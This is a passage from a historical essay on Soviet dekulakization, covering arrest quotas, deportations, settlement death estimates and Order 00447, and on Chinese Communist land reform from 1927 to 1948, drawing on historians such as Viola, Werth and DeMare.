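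Officials hurried partly because kulaks were trying to sell their property before it could be seized. Viola's *The Campaign to Eliminate the Kulak as a Class, Winter 1929–1930* (1986) reports that a horse in the Kuban, a grain district of the North Caucasus, sold for 80 to 100 rubles before the rush to sell and 20 rubles by early January. In one Middle Volga district, prices fell so low that peasants let their horses starve and, with the local vet's help, claimed insurance worth four or five times the market price. At a meeting in the Lower Volga, some officials objected that the central timetable was too slow and wanted to finish dekulakization in five days, before kulaks could divide their property and flee.

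### Exceeding the quotas

The OGPU arrested 140,724 people as first-category kulaks between 1 January and 15 April 1930, more than twice the Politburo's target of 60,000. It arrested another 142,993 by 1 October, bringing the total to 283,717, nearly five times the target. Comparing the full total with the target is slightly unfair, because the target covered four months and only nine regions. In the Central Black Earth region, the OGPU had arrested 7,183 people by 15 February, against a quota of 3,000 to 5,000 for the whole campaign.

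Even the OGPU classified only 124,889 of those arrested, or 44 per cent, as kulaks. The share fell from 56 per cent in the first period to 32 per cent in the second. The Dmitriev Affair treats the 44 per cent as the share who farmed at all, but the true share was probably higher, since the police also arrested some middle and poor peasants. The 5,272 people arrested in the North Caucasus by mid-February included 3,604 kulaks, 714 former traders, 315 members of the clergy, 118 former tsarist policemen and gendarmes, and six poor peasants.

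Yagoda wrote an angry note in the margin of the North Caucasus list, asking why his men were arresting priests. They could have cited the OGPU's order of 2 February, which had widened the first category to include active members of church councils, former landlords, moneylenders, speculators and former White officers, who had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war. The campaign gave the police a chance to arrest people they had long been watching. According to Werth (2011), in *Dekulakisation as mass violence*, the OGPU alone drew up the first-category lists, mostly from card files on suspects that it had built up over the years.

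Officials also had reasons to exceed their quotas. Far Outliers' *Trouble Filling the Quotas for 'Kulaks'* (2008) reports that districts gave each village a quota, and that many regions deliberately exceeded theirs to show the vigilance they thought their superiors expected. In the Urals the slogan was "better to overcount kulaks than to undercount them". An official who found too few kulaks could lose his job for leniency, while one who found too many was more likely to be reprimanded. In June, the justice commissar, Nikolai Yanson, said his staff had fought excesses in February in "rather difficult conditions" because extremism had then been in fashion.

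Property was another incentive. The Politburo ordered officials to pay a kulak's debts out of his confiscated goods and give the remaining tools and animals to the collective farm, where they counted as the joining fee of poor peasants and labourers. A new collective farm with few horses could therefore get more by identifying another kulak.

Moscow tried to limit the arrests. On 5 February Stanislav Messing, an OGPU leader, told the regions to keep strictly to their assigned numbers and stop racing each other to make arrests. The Central Committee reprimanded five regions at about the same time. These measures evidently had little effect, since the police made more than 140,000 further arrests after mid-April.

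By the end of 1930 the state had deported about 113,000 families, or 551,000 people, short of its exile quota of 150,000 families. Arrests needed only police and a prison, but each trainload of exiles also needed wagons, guards and a region willing to take them. In early February the OGPU scheduled 404 trains of 1,760 people each to carry 142,000 families. Within days Yagoda cut the first round to 60,000 families because several regions were not ready. Siberian officials had offered to take 75,000 families but refused to cooperate when Moscow rejected their request for 41 to 60 million rubles. When Northern officials tried to cut their region's spring intake to 30,000, Stalin personally ordered the regional party secretary, Sergei Bergavinov, to prepare for at least 50,000.

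### How much control Moscow had

In her 1986 article, Viola called the winter campaign "spontaneous", by which she meant disorganized rather than voluntary. She argued that officials at each level raised the numbers as they passed them down, and that central control was "nonexistent or ineffective". After the police archives opened, she attributed a much larger role to the OGPU but still concluded that there was "no master plan".

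Figures from Siberia support the view that the campaign had several sources. Between late 1929 and mid-1930, officials there dekulakized 59,200 farms. They took 26,200 of these under the government decree of 1 February and 25,300 through older penalties, either court judgments or the fivefold fines for unpaid grain.

Moscow was nevertheless responsible for much of the disorder. Stalin cut detail from the decree of 5 January, and he and his allies left it with only weak warnings against abuses. In November 1929, when a speaker at a Central Committee meeting read out a local official's warning of chaos, Stalin interrupted to ask whether he thought everything could "be organized ahead of time". Regional leaders decided when to start and often chose higher numbers, but they were carrying out a policy that Stalin had announced and deliberately left vague. The Politburo also gave the OGPU power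 to sentence people without a court, which made it easier for the regions to go too far.

### Village meetings and brigades

The first-category lists came from police files, but the Politburo wanted villagers to take part in choosing whom to exile. District authorities were supposed to base their second-category lists on decisions by meetings of collective farmers, labourers and poor peasants. In practice, party activists and members of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, usually wrote the lists and then brought them to a meeting for approval. In the Moscow region, meetings and village councils were compiling lists from 19 January, before the decree existed.

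Daniel thinks the meetings served to make dekulakization look like a class conflict within the village. He adds that almost every village had people who enjoyed labelling their neighbours, some out of envy and some for gain, and that few really believed in the collective farm. The evidence for their motives is limited because a peasant who spoke against the list risked being added to it.

The grounds for calling someone a kulak could be trivial. Werth lists peasants who had sold grain at market, hired a man for the harvest in 1925 or 1926, or gone to church too often. One had killed a pig in September 1929 to eat it, which officials described as keeping it from "socialist appropriation". Neighbours could settle old scores by reporting such things.

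The victims' actual wealth is harder to establish. Rakov (2008), in *Social and Economic Dimensions of Southern Ural Dekulaked Peasants (1930-1934)*, built a database of 1,024 dekulakized families in the Southern Urals to test whether the campaign mainly hit successful middle peasants. He notes that earlier averages for dekulakized households in the Urals were almost the same as those for ordinary peasants. Those averages may understate the victims' former wealth, since many families had sold animals and tools before officials inventoried their property.

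In each district, the party secretary, the head of the local government and the OGPU chief ran the campaign as a three-man committee. Under them, brigades went from house to house. The brigades included factory workers and party members from the towns, local officials, policemen and village activists. The Politburo sent 2,500 experienced party members to help for four months, in addition to the Twenty-Five Thousanders, workers who, according to Siegelbaum, went to the villages to assist with collectivization.

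The rules required brigades to list and value everything they took. Police in Smolensk reported that brigades instead stripped families of winter clothes and shoes, left people standing in their underwear, and took pillows from under babies' heads. Officials auctioned some houses for one ruble and cows for 20 or 30 kopeks, about a hundredth of what they were worth. Another police report described brigades beating people, firing over their heads and forcing them to dig their own graves. The OGPU had little reason to invent abuses by its own side, so these reports are strong evidence that the abuses happened, but not of how common they were.

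That spring, a commission led by Bergavinov, the Northern party secretary, examined complaints from about 23,000 exiled families. By its final figures, officials had wrongly exiled about 10 per cent of them, even by the government's own rules, and another 12 per cent were doubtful cases. Two members dissented and said the error rate reached 60 per cent in some areas. Bergavinov, who was defending the party's policy as well as reviewing it, called such claims slander. Yagoda opposed sending the wrongly exiled home because it would complicate further dekulakization, and most of them had to stay in the North.

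### Dekulakization as a threat

Peasants who saw a brigade empty a neighbour's house had a strong reason to join the collective farm. Historians disagree about whether Moscow intended this. Moshe Lewin argued that Stalin meant dekulakization to drive most peasants into the farms. The Japanese historian Ueno likewise calls dekulakization the decisive lever of collectivization. He traces the method to the grain campaigns, when officials learned that grain was easy to collect wherever they treated the kulaks harshly.

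Viola agreed that many local officials used the threat in this way but doubted that the leadership had planned it. The decree applied mainly to districts already collectivizing, and the most important grain regions made their largest gains before 1 February. Stalin's secret orders also fit her view. In his *Telegram to the party organizations on collectivization and "dispossession"* (1930), sent on the day the Politburo approved the decree, he complained that some regions had abandoned collectivization to concentrate on taking kulaks' property. He told them that the party's policy lay "not in naked dispossession" but in building collective farms.

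Peasants had good reason to be afraid before the decree arrived, because officials had been expelling kulaks since 1929 and Stalin had publicly promised that December to eliminate them. The timing is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. Stalin's telegram shows that he did not want local officials to seize farms and stop there, but not that he objected to using fear to get peasants to join collective farms.

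### Revolts and the March retreat

The OGPU recorded 13,754 mass disorders in the countryside in 1930, most of them in the first five months, and 13,794 acts that it classed as terrorism. In 1929 it had counted only 1,307 mass disorders, a small part of the rural unrest it recorded that year. The Presidential Library puts the number of participants in the 1930 disorders at more than 2.4 million, or about 175 people per disorder. The police may have missed small protests or exaggerated others, but such errors could not explain a tenfold rise.

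Ukraine's western districts had some of the worst unrest. Euromaidan Press' *How Stalin crushed the Euromaidan of 1930* reports 251 protests in the Shepetivka district in March and 146 around Tulchyn. In the Teofipol area, groups of about 30 villagers grew to 200 or 300 within a few days.

The government also worried about the army, because most soldiers were peasants. Villagers wrote tens of thousands of letters telling sons, brothers and husbands in uniform what the brigades had done, and some went to the barracks to ask for help. The OGPU ordered its men to read all soldiers' mail and, except in emergencies, to keep Red Army troops out of the operation. In all, it used 7,257 of its own troops and borrowed 4,200 soldiers.

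On 2 March Pravda published Stalin's article "Dizzy with Success". In it he boasted that half of all peasant farms had joined collectives by 20 February (*Menestys panee pään pyörälle*, the Finnish translation on Marxists Internet Archive). He then blamed local officials for forcing peasants to join and said that membership had to be voluntary. The accusation had some basis, since party newspapers had printed warnings against dekulakizing middle peasants since January. But the officials had been working to Central Committee deadlines, and Stalin himself had approved the quotas.

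Peasants took Stalin at his word, and about eight million families left the collective farms in the following months. By 1 July, 23.6 per cent of farms were still collectivized, less than half the share he had claimed in February but six times the level of a year earlier.

The retreat helped the kulaks much less. On 5 March, three days after the article appeared, the Politburo ordered the exile of all kulaks from the border zones of Belorussia and western Ukraine, whether or not their villages were collectivizing, starting with ethnic Poles. It expected to remove between 13,000 and 18,500 families. Trains kept leaving through March and April, and 98,002 families, or 501,290 people, had left their villages under guard by 6 May.

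## Exile, deaths and repeated persecution, 1930–1938

The first trains of deported families left in the middle of February 1930. The OGPU had set the rules for them two weeks earlier. Each train was to have 44 wagons of 40 people, and each wagon a stove, 28 plank beds, two buckets for boiled water and one for human waste. A family was allowed to bring up to 30 poods of belongings (about 490 kg), including two months' food. The guards were allowed to shoot at anyone who tried to escape, and they had to shut the doors tightly near Moscow.

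Many families arrived with much less, because the brigades had already taken their food and winter clothes. Viola describes deportees from Maikop, in the south, who reached the Urals in summer clothing, some of them barefoot. Some trains travelled for sixteen days. One from the Lower Volga carried more than 190 people over seventy. The OGPU complained to its regional office that people of eighty or ninety were hardly a danger to the revolution, and later told it to stop exiling families in which nobody could work.

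Few people died on the way into exile, according to incomplete police records. Guards on 189 trains took off 390 sick passengers and recorded 58 deaths, 47 of them children. At the planned 1,760 people per train, these trains would have carried about 330,000 people. Families hid illness so that the guards would not separate them, but even if ten times as many people died as were recorded, the journey would account for only a small part of the death toll.

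### Barracks, churches and dugouts

By 26 March, 169,901 people had arrived in the Northern region. The OGPU judged 45,613 of them fit for work and sent them ahead to fell timber or build the settlements. Most of the others waited in barracks and churches in towns such as Arkhangelsk and Vologda, with about one square metre each. The first ration was 1,300 calories a day, roughly half of what an adult needs. A health inspector reported in March that people were using every available bucket for waste and had nothing left to boil water in. By the end of the month, 5,293 deportees had fallen ill in Arkhangelsk alone and 200 had died, 189 of them children.

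In April the OGPU allowed relatives to take children under fourteen home, but lowered the age limit to ten the next day. By December, 35,400 children had been sent back from the North.

From the railway, families often had to travel hundreds more kilometres by sledge, by cart or on foot. Officials in Tomsk district, in Western Siberia, admitted that they could not transport the two months' supplies families were entitled to bring. Many deportees therefore began their exile without food or tools. In September 1930 authorities in Arkhangelsk province reported that they had built seven of 1,641 planned living quarters. Families who had tools dug a *zemlianka*, a hole in the ground roofed with branches.

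Some deportees fought back, usually when officials tried to split up families or move them further into the forest. Near Kotlas on 19 March, 1,500 people refused to go on to their settlement. Someone rang the alarm bell, and a crowd of 7,000 gathered and tried to disarm the OGPU men. A detachment of 2,000 troops on skis dispersed them.

### What the planners knew

The OGPU's representative in the North, Austrin, submitted his plan on 26 January 1930, before any train had left. He expected about 350,000 people, planned barracks for 100,000 to 120,000, and requested 100 rifles and 200 hand grenades for the operation. Until June he intended to move only able-bodied adults out of the transit towns, while mothers with children and the elderly stayed behind. Of the people who had arrived by late March, 73 per cent were unfit for work. At that rate, 350,000 arrivals would have included about 256,000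 people unfit for work, who would have had to wait in barracks built for fewer than half that number. Austrin could not have known the exact percentage, but he knew that whole peasant families were coming.

Regional officials asked for more money and materials, but the OGPU repeatedly called their requests "exaggerated". Officials in the Urals requested 3.7 million rubles for barracks. In February the OGPU gave them 500,000 rubles to house 15,000 families temporarily, or about 33 rubles per family.

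There were limits to what the state could do. Land surveyors said they normally needed four years to prepare an area for settlers, and this time they had a few months. Doctors, timber and carts were in short supply. But the Politburo had chosen the timetable, and when Bergavinov, the Northern party secretary, tried to take fewer people, Stalin overruled him. On 27 March Bergavinov telegraphed the Politburo, pleading for medical help. According to Viola, the Politburo responded by forbidding the press to mention typhus. Other agencies did act, and by 10 April the government had assigned 1.5 million rubles to fighting epidemics.

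None of these papers contains a plan to kill the deportees. The leadership wanted their labour in the forests and mines, and repeatedly ordered officials to let them keep food and warm boots. The state's inability to provide for the deportees reasonably explains some of the deaths in the first weeks, but it explains much less after that, because the deportation trains kept running after reports of the deaths came in.

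It is weaker still for 1931. That February the Politburo planned to exile another 200,000 to 300,000 families, and between May and September the OGPU deported 265,795 families, or 1,243,860 people, more than twice as many as in the whole of 1930. By then the leadership had a year of reports on hunger and disease in the settlements. It improved the organization, and officials abandoned fewer families in open country. Even so, *DEKULAKIZATION* (Werth 2024), a reposted extract from Werth's 2011 article, gives death rates for 1931 of 1.3 per cent a month in Kazakhstan and 0.8 per cent in Western Siberia. Among infants, 8 to 12 per cent died each month. At 10 per cent a month, only 28 of every hundred babies would be alive after a year.

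The evidence fits knowing neglect by officials better than a plan to kill the settlers or a simple inability to provide for them. Officials came closer to a deliberate choice in the winter of 1932–1933, when they drastically cut the settlers' rations while food was scarce everywhere. They attributed most of the deaths that followed to "food dystrophy", or starvation.

### Commandants and hired labour

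A commandant ran each special settlement. In April 1930 the North had only one commandant for every 5,000 exiles, which made escape easy. The OGPU therefore made the exiles guard one another. It chose an elder for every ten people to watch for runaways, had all of them sign that they were collectively responsible, and offered local people rewards for catching anyone who fled. To make the censors' work easier, it limited exiles' incoming mail to postcards, telegrams, money and parcels.

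In the first year, deportees did little of the labour that was supposed to help justify the deportations. Werth estimates that by the end of 1930 fewer than 10 per cent of the adults had been put to work. This is hard to reconcile with the OGPU's report that it had immediately employed 45,613 people in the North, unless much of that early work was brief. In the Urals, only 8 per cent of 200,000 deportees had productive jobs in April 1931.

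The OGPU took over the settlements from the civilian authorities in mid-1931. It ran them through a network of commandants' offices and hired out the settlers, for a commission, to state enterprises that cut timber or mined coal and gold. The enterprises were supposed to provide housing, schools and food. Managers usually expected the settlers to produce 30 to 50 per cent more than other workers and paid them very little, if at all. Settlers could not leave their assigned district and had no fixed date of release.

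### Half a million missing people

On 1 January 1932 the OGPU counted everyone in the settlements. It found far fewer people than it had sent there:

- deported in 1930 and 1931: about 1,804,000;
- present on 1 January 1932: 1,317,022;
- missing: about 487,000.

Many of the missing had died and many had run away. Werth extrapolates from local police reports that 200,000 to 250,000 people escaped in these two years, which leaves roughly 250,000 to 300,000 deaths. The Dmitriev Affair, which excerpts another of Werth's works, attributes half the loss to escape and half to death.

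This subtraction counts everyone who did not escape as dead, but the 35,400 children sent home from the North had neither escaped nor died. Excluding them lowers the estimate to between 200,000 and 250,000 deaths. Officials also released some people they had exiled by mistake, which would lower it a little further. Correcting for births would raise it, because each baby born in exile and counted in 1932 offsets a death in the subtraction.

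The number of escapes is the weakest part of the calculation. Viola reports 48,485 escapes up to October 1930 and 21,560 recaptures, so about 27,000 people remained at large. For Werth's estimate to be right, at least another 173,000 must have got away in the next fifteen months. That is possible, because the settlements held many more people in 1931, but if fewer got away, more must have died.

The death rates offer a rough check. About 500,000 people spent nine months of 1930 and all of 1931 in exile, and another 1.24 million spent an average of about half of 1931 there, for a total of around 1.5 million person-years. At the annual death rates of 10 and 16 per cent that Werth reports for Western Siberia and Kazakhstan, between 150,000 and 240,000 people would have died. Conditions in the North in 1930 may have been worse than in either region, so a total of 200,000 to 300,000 deaths for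 the two years seems reasonable.

The 207,010 escapes that police recorded during 1932 cannot explain the gap, because the people who fled that year were still in the settlements on 1 January and are included in the 1,317,022. Escapes, minus 37,978 recaptures, reduced the settlements' population by about 169,000 in 1932, and deaths reduced it by another 90,000. The population fell by only 207,000, to 1,110,000, so births and new deportations must have added some 52,000 people.

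### Estimates of the dead

Deaths in the settlements continued at a high rate, with over 90,000 in 1932 and 151,600 in 1933. Adding these to the losses of 1930–1931 brings Werth to more than half a million, or 22 per cent of the 2.3 million people deported by the end of 1933. Other published totals cover different groups and periods:

| Estimate | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
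| 20,000–30,000 | Death sentences by extrajudicial boards, 1930–1932 | Sentences by ordinary courts, killings in the villages |
| 250,000–300,000 (Werth) | Deaths of deportees, 1930–1931 | Executions, deaths in labour camps |
| Over 500,000 (Werth) | Deaths of deportees, 1930–1933 | Executions, deaths in labour camps |
| 530,000–600,000 (Hildermeier) | Deaths in transit and in special settlements up to 1953 | Famine deaths elsewhere |

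The last range, from the German historian Manfred Hildermeier, looks low for the period it covers. Werth's total reaches half a million by the end of 1933, so Hildermeier's range would leave at most 100,000 deaths for the next twenty years, including the war. Viola wrote in 2000 of "tens of thousands of deaths", which is certainly too low, since the settlements' administration recorded more than 240,000 in 1932 and 1933 alone.

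None of these estimates includes deaths among the 300,000 to 350,000 people whom the OGPU sent straight to the camps as first-category kulaks. Even without those deaths, about twenty people died in exile for every person the boards sentenced to death.

### Livestock and the famine of 1932–1933

The famine killed millions of people who had never been deported. Werth's *Famine, 1931-1933* puts excess deaths in 1933 at 300,000 to 400,000 in the Lower and Middle Volga alone. Some deported settlers also starved that year, so adding settler deaths to famine deaths can count them twice.

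Dekulakization contributed to the famine, but the loss of the farmers themselves was probably a small part of it. The roughly 379,000 families deported in 1930 and 1931 made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's peasant households. Werth's wider count is more than 5 million people, or about 4 per cent of the peasantry, who were expropriated or sold up in a hurry to avoid it. They were often better farmers than their neighbours, but in the grain regions the kulak farms' share of output had already fallen to 5.7 per cent by 1929.

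The loss of animals mattered more. Stalin told a party congress in January 1934 that the number of horses had fallen from 34 million in 1929 to 16.6 million in 1933, and the number of cattle from 68.1 million to 38.6 million. Horses pulled most of the ploughs, and the new factories could not build tractors fast enough to replace them. Collective farms with too few horses ploughed and sowed late, and lost more of the crop at harvest. Cows and pigs had also been a reserve of food for bad years. The smaller herds ate less grain, though, which offset a little of the damage.

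Deported kulaks could not have owned most of the 17 million missing horses. Many other peasants slaughtered or sold their animals to keep them from the collective farm or to avoid being labeled kulaks. Other animals died on the collective farms from lack of fodder and care. Dekulakization therefore did much of its damage by frightening peasants who were never listed as kulaks.

The state collected so much grain that lower production led to starvation. After the good harvest of 1930, it took more than 21 million tonnes, twice as much as in 1927–1928. That success encouraged the Politburo to order the deportations of 1931. But when the next harvests were poor, the state kept demanding large amounts of grain, which left villages without reserves, much as requisition had before the famine of 1921.

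### "Former kulaks" in Order 00447

Conditions in the settlements slowly improved after 1933. Recorded escapes fell from 215,856 that year to 43,070 in 1935. The political police, which became part of a new commissariat, the NKVD, in 1934, made a propaganda album of the Northern settlements. *Setting the pattern for "special settlements"*, from European Memories of the Gulag, reproduces photographs from the album, including one of a settler honoured for raising fourteen piglets from a single litter. In the album's captions, the labour villages are described as "a school for re-moulding".

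The 1936 constitution formally restored the settlers' civil rights, but early in 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, and Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief prosecutor, proposed keeping them where they were. Settlers would be able to travel within their own province from 1939 and around the country from 1940. In *The Great Terror*, a chapter of their biography of Yezhov, Jansen and Petrov (2002) report that regional leaders were complaining about kulaks who had returned from exile and were "making all kinds of demands".

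Many former kulaks were no longer in custody. Between 1932 and 1935 the police recorded 553,553 escapes and only 170,870 recaptures. Some people fled more than once, and others must have died, but hundreds of thousands were living under false papers in towns, on building sites and on collective farms. Others had served their sentences and gone home. The police still had index cards on these people, even though they no longer had the farms for which they had been classed as kulaks.

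On 2 July 1937 the Politburo told regional leaders to register all the kulaks and criminals who had returned home and to have the "most hostile" shot. The regions had five days to report how many people they wanted to execute and how many to imprison. Moscow province alone registered 41,305. Yezhov's Order 00447 followed on 30 July. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) gives most of its text. The first three groups on Yezhov's list were former kulaks: those who had returned after serving their sentences, those who had escaped or hidden from dekulakization, and those who had belonged to "insurrectionary" groups. Priests, former Whites, members of banned parties and ordinary criminals came after them.

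The wording limited the order to people still engaged in "anti-Soviet" activity, but the procedure gave the police little reason to observe the limit. Panels of three officials, called troikas, decided cases from the file without seeing the accused, and there was no appeal. According to Gregory's chapter *The Great Terror*, the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death on 9 October 1937. Gregory concludes that people were targeted for who they were rather than for anything they had done.

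Like the Politburo in 1930, Yezhov set quotas by region and divided the victims into categories, but this time the first category meant death:

| | Original quota | Sentenced by November 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 75,950 | 386,798 |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 380,599 |
| **Total** | **268,950** | **767,397** |

Yezhov banned the unauthorized increases that had been common in 1930 but invited requests for higher quotas, which he and Stalin usually approved. Stalin raised Omsk province's execution quota from 1,000 to 8,000, and by December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death. Yezhov told one regional chief that it was "better too far than not far enough", much like the Urals slogan of seven years earlier. Jansen and Petrov nevertheless find that most regions kept strictly to their quotas. The centre therefore controlled the growth in numbers much more than it had in 1930.

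The 386,798 people sentenced to death under Order 00447 included clergy, criminals and others as well as former kulaks. Jansen and Petrov count another 247,157 death sentences in separate operations against Poles, Germans and other national groups. *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs* (2008), a review of Werth's book, estimates that the kulak and national operations together accounted for over 90 per cent of the victims of 1937–1938. Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to Order 00447, but this appears to be the total for all the mass operations and trials of those years.

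The order was more lenient than the 1930 decree in its treatment of families. In most cases the NKVD left the families of the condemned where they were, although it registered them and kept them under observation.

### Release

The government released the deportees in stages. From October 1938 their children could leave the settlements at sixteen to study or work, if the police had nothing against them. During the war the government drafted many of the men into the army and freed their families. When Stalin died in 1953, there were still more than 2.8 million special settlers in some thirty categories, according to European Memories of the Gulag. Most belonged to nationalities deported in the 1940s under the system first built for kulaks. In August 1954 the government lifted the remaining restrictions on former kulaks, but it did not return their farms. A Russian law of 1991 recognized deported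 families as victims of political repression and offered limited compensation for lost property.

The effects of dekulakization on the kulaks' home regions are hard to isolate. The main grain districts lost many kulaks, but these districts were also collectivized early and suffered famine in 1933, and the German army later occupied a large part of them. Any of these events could explain why a village was still poor in 1950.

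## Rent reduction, land seizure and civil war in China, 1927–1949

The Chinese Communist Party confiscated landlords' land in the early 1930s, but during the war with Japan it limited itself to cutting the rents they charged. It returned to seizing land in 1946 as its war with the Nationalists spread.

### Mao's case for terror

In early 1927 the Communists and Nationalists were still allies, and their army had recently driven a warlord out of Hunan province. Peasant associations then took over many of the province's villages. Mao spent 32 days in five counties and wrote a report answering critics, some in his own party, who thought the associations were going too far. By his count, the associations had grown from at most 400,000 members to two million in four months. Members fined landlords, ate their pigs and grain, and paraded them through the villages in tall paper hats.

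Mao thought it was "necessary to create terror for a while in every rural area" for two reasons. He argued that peasants knew exactly which landlords had been cruel and very seldom punished anyone more than he deserved, and that the landlords' authority was so old that only the greatest force could break it. These reasons are hard to reconcile. Mao said peasants must exceed "proper limits", but they had no need to if they judged so accurately. Humiliating a harmless landlord would also show the village who was now in charge, so breaking the landlords' authority did not depend on any particular landlord's guilt.

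His evidence that the peasants were accurate was weak too. He gathered it at meetings with experienced peasants and party organizers, in villages where, as he noted, people outside the associations could only speak well of them.

Later in 1927 the Nationalists turned on the Communists, who retreated to the countryside and confiscated landlords' land in the southern territory they held until 1934.

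### Lower rents during the war with Japan

When Japan invaded in 1937, the party stopped confiscating land because it had made a new alliance with the Nationalists and did not want landlords to side with the Japanese. It cut rents and interest instead, and pressed harder for the cuts from 1943. The usual rent cut was a quarter, so a tenant who had paid half his harvest would now pay 37.5 per cent. The Nationalists had already made 37.5 per cent the legal maximum but seldom enforced it.

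Governments in the Communist areas also taxed larger incomes at higher rates. Suppose a landlord lets out fields that yield 100 piculs of grain. He receives 50 at the old rent and 37.5 after the cut. If he then pays a tax of 30 per cent (a rate chosen for illustration), he keeps about 26. He has lost almost half his income but still owns the land.

Some landlords responded by selling land. The party's directive of May 1946, printed in Liu's *Selected Works* (2020), mentions landlords willing to sell after the rent cuts and recommends giving their tenants the first chance to buy. The moderate policy was therefore already moving some land to the people who farmed it.

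The party kept this policy for a while after Japan surrendered. In a directive of 7 November 1945, published in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao called civil war "already a fact" but still asked only for lower rents and higher wages. His plan for 1946 repeated the instruction on rents. On 31 December 1945, Liu Shaoqi told the party's leaders in Manchuria that only such measures would keep the local people from shunning the troops. Party leaders were thus using rural reform to help the army before they endorsed taking land.

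### The directive of May 1946

By the spring of 1946 peasants in several provinces were acquiring land during campaigns against wartime collaborators. Liu drafted the directive of 4 May to approve what they had done and extend it. He presented the policy as a response to peasant demands, although party organizers had been running the campaigns.

The directive named only major collaborators as people whose land peasants could simply confiscate and divide. Other landlords would usually lose theirs through "settling accounts". Villagers added up the excess rent and interest a landlord had charged, the property he had seized and the taxes he had shifted onto them, and he sold land to pay the bill. A hypothetical landlord who had overcharged a tenant by 8 piculs a year for ten years would owe 80 piculs, which few small landlords had in store. He would then sign over a field and write out the deed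 himself. Liu liked these methods because they gave the peasants a legal claim. The Soviet fines of 1929 also turned a debt into the loss of a farm, but in China the landlord's neighbours drew up the bill and received the land.

Liu set many limits. Landlords were to keep enough land to live on, and small landlords' disputes were to be settled by mediation. Officials were to leave shops and factories alone, return any land taken from middle peasants, and avoid executions and fatal beatings except where a court had sentenced someone for heinous crimes. In September 1947 he explained that the country had still hoped for peace in 1946, and that people would have blamed the party for the civil war if it had called for equal distribution then.

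The same directive gave local officials until the end of 1946 to solve most of the land problem, and it allowed them to take some land from rich peasants if "the demands of the masses" made this unavoidable. The party's Central China Bureau made full use of this exception. DeMare's *Production in Revolution* describes how a work team of party organizers from outside E'qian village, in Jiangsu province, led the village's poor in attacks on rich peasants as well as landlords. A top party leader praised the team as a model. The bureau let its officials take even the fields that rich peasants worked themselves if the poor needed them and no more than 10 per cent of households lost land.

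### Equal shares, 1947

Full-scale civil war began in the summer of 1946, and the Communists faced a much larger Nationalist army. The party needed recruits, porters and grain, and land was the most valuable thing it could offer in return. Landlords also became less useful as allies after the war with Japan ended. Li, in a study of recruitment, cites research finding that the party collected more tax after land reform because it could claim some of the grain that tenants had been paying in rent.

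From July to September 1947 Liu chaired a conference that drafted the Outline Land Law, which the party issued in October. It ended landlord ownership and gave everyone in a village, landlords included, an equal share of the land. The main changes were these:

| | Landlords | Rich peasants | Middle peasants |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with Japan | Keep their land at lower rents | Keep their land | Keep their land |
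| May 1946 | Lose most of it through settlements | Normally keep what they farm | Keep their land |
| October 1947 | Keep an equal share | Lose their surplus | May lose some, if they agree |
| Early 1948 | Keep a share, with fewer attacks | Left alone at first in new areas | Get back property wrongly taken |

Liu told the conference that landlords "must be brought to their knees" but should receive land as soon as they gave in. He thought the worst mistake would be for officials to hand out the land themselves before villagers had "fallen out with the landlords", because he feared the new pattern of ownership would not last. A peasant could quietly return a field he had been given, but this was much harder after he had denounced its owner in public.

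He blamed the slow progress of 1946 partly on landlords and rich peasants who had joined the party, and called for a purge. This made it dangerous for a village official to protect a neighbour. Liu noted that officials from richer families were deliberately taking extreme positions to avoid suspicion, and that many party members thought it better to err on the "Left", meaning by doing too much, than on the "Right". Soviet officials had faced similar pressure in 1930, when it was safer to find too many kulaks than too few.

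### The killings of 1947 and the correction of 1948

In the summer of 1947, a party report from the Northeast recommended a campaign of "digging out treasures". According to DeMare, activists in this and similar campaigns tortured and killed people to make them reveal hidden wealth. Victims who had nothing left had no way to prove it. The party counted 250,000 deaths among landlords and rich peasants in north China that year, according to DeMare's book *Land Wars*, as quoted by Batson.

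Landlords who had fled formed bands known as the Homecoming Legion and followed Nationalist troops back to reclaim their property. They killed people too, including 1,595 farmers in Cangshan county, Shandong. Villagers who had taken a landlord's land therefore had a practical reason to want him dead.

In early 1948 Xi Zhongxun, a senior party leader in the Northwest, wrote to Mao about the violence. He reported that within five days attackers in one Shaanxi county had drowned people in vats of salt water and burned others to death with boiling oil. At a school for party members' children, pupils as young as seven had been denounced as the landlords' "running dogs". Xi called such events rare but said they had left peasants too frightened to bury the dead. Elsewhere a league of poor peasants had threatened to stone villagers who refused to join in.

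Xi also questioned the policy of relying on the poorest villagers. He argued that most people in his region were already middle peasants. This mattered because a league of the poor was by then a minority with power over most of the village. He also claimed that many of those who were still poor were lazy, which was harsh and probably unfair to widows and the sick. Hard-working peasants, he added, were now afraid to prosper in case their neighbours took their grain.

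In January 1948 Ren Bishi, one of the party's top leaders, gave a speech calling on the party to correct its mistakes. Mao moved cautiously in the same direction. He still listed party members' fear of distributing landlords' land among their errors in *On Some Important Problems of the Party's Present Policy* (1948), issued on 18 January. On 11 February he criticized the party's newspapers for promoting the interests of the poor alone in *Correct the "Left" Errors in Land Reform Propaganda* (1948). Four days later, in *Essential Points in Land Reform in the New Liberated Areas* (1948), he told officials to take two or three years over the reform instead of a few months.

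In a speech that spring, Mao prohibited courts from using physical violence and banned the indiscriminate killing of ordinary landlords and rich peasants, though he still wanted the worst "local tyrants" executed. Liu had already told officials in May 1946 to avoid fatal beatings, but the leadership was also urging them to go further then. It had stopped doing so by the time of Mao's speech.

The party showed restraint largely for military reasons. Officers and soldiers had relatives among the middle and rich peasants, and frightened farmers grew less food. Deng Xiaoping, then a senior political officer in the army, called it "adventurist" to carry out land reform quickly in places the army did not fully control. By mid-1948 the party had suspended most land reform and gone back to reducing rents and interest. As it approached victory in 1949, it began planning to seize land again.

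### Long Bow village

William Hinton, an American teaching at a university in Communist territory, spent the spring and summer of 1948 with a work team in a Shanxi village of about 1,000 people. He called it Long Bow, and described what he saw and heard there in *Fanshen* (1966). Frog in Well's *Notes on William Hinton's Fanshen* give his figures for the village before land reform:

| | Share of people | Share of land |
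|---|---|---|
| Landlords and rich peasants | 7% | 18% |
| Middle peasants | 40% | 45% |
| Poor peasants and hired labourers | 53% | 24% |
| Religious and clan associations | – | 13% |

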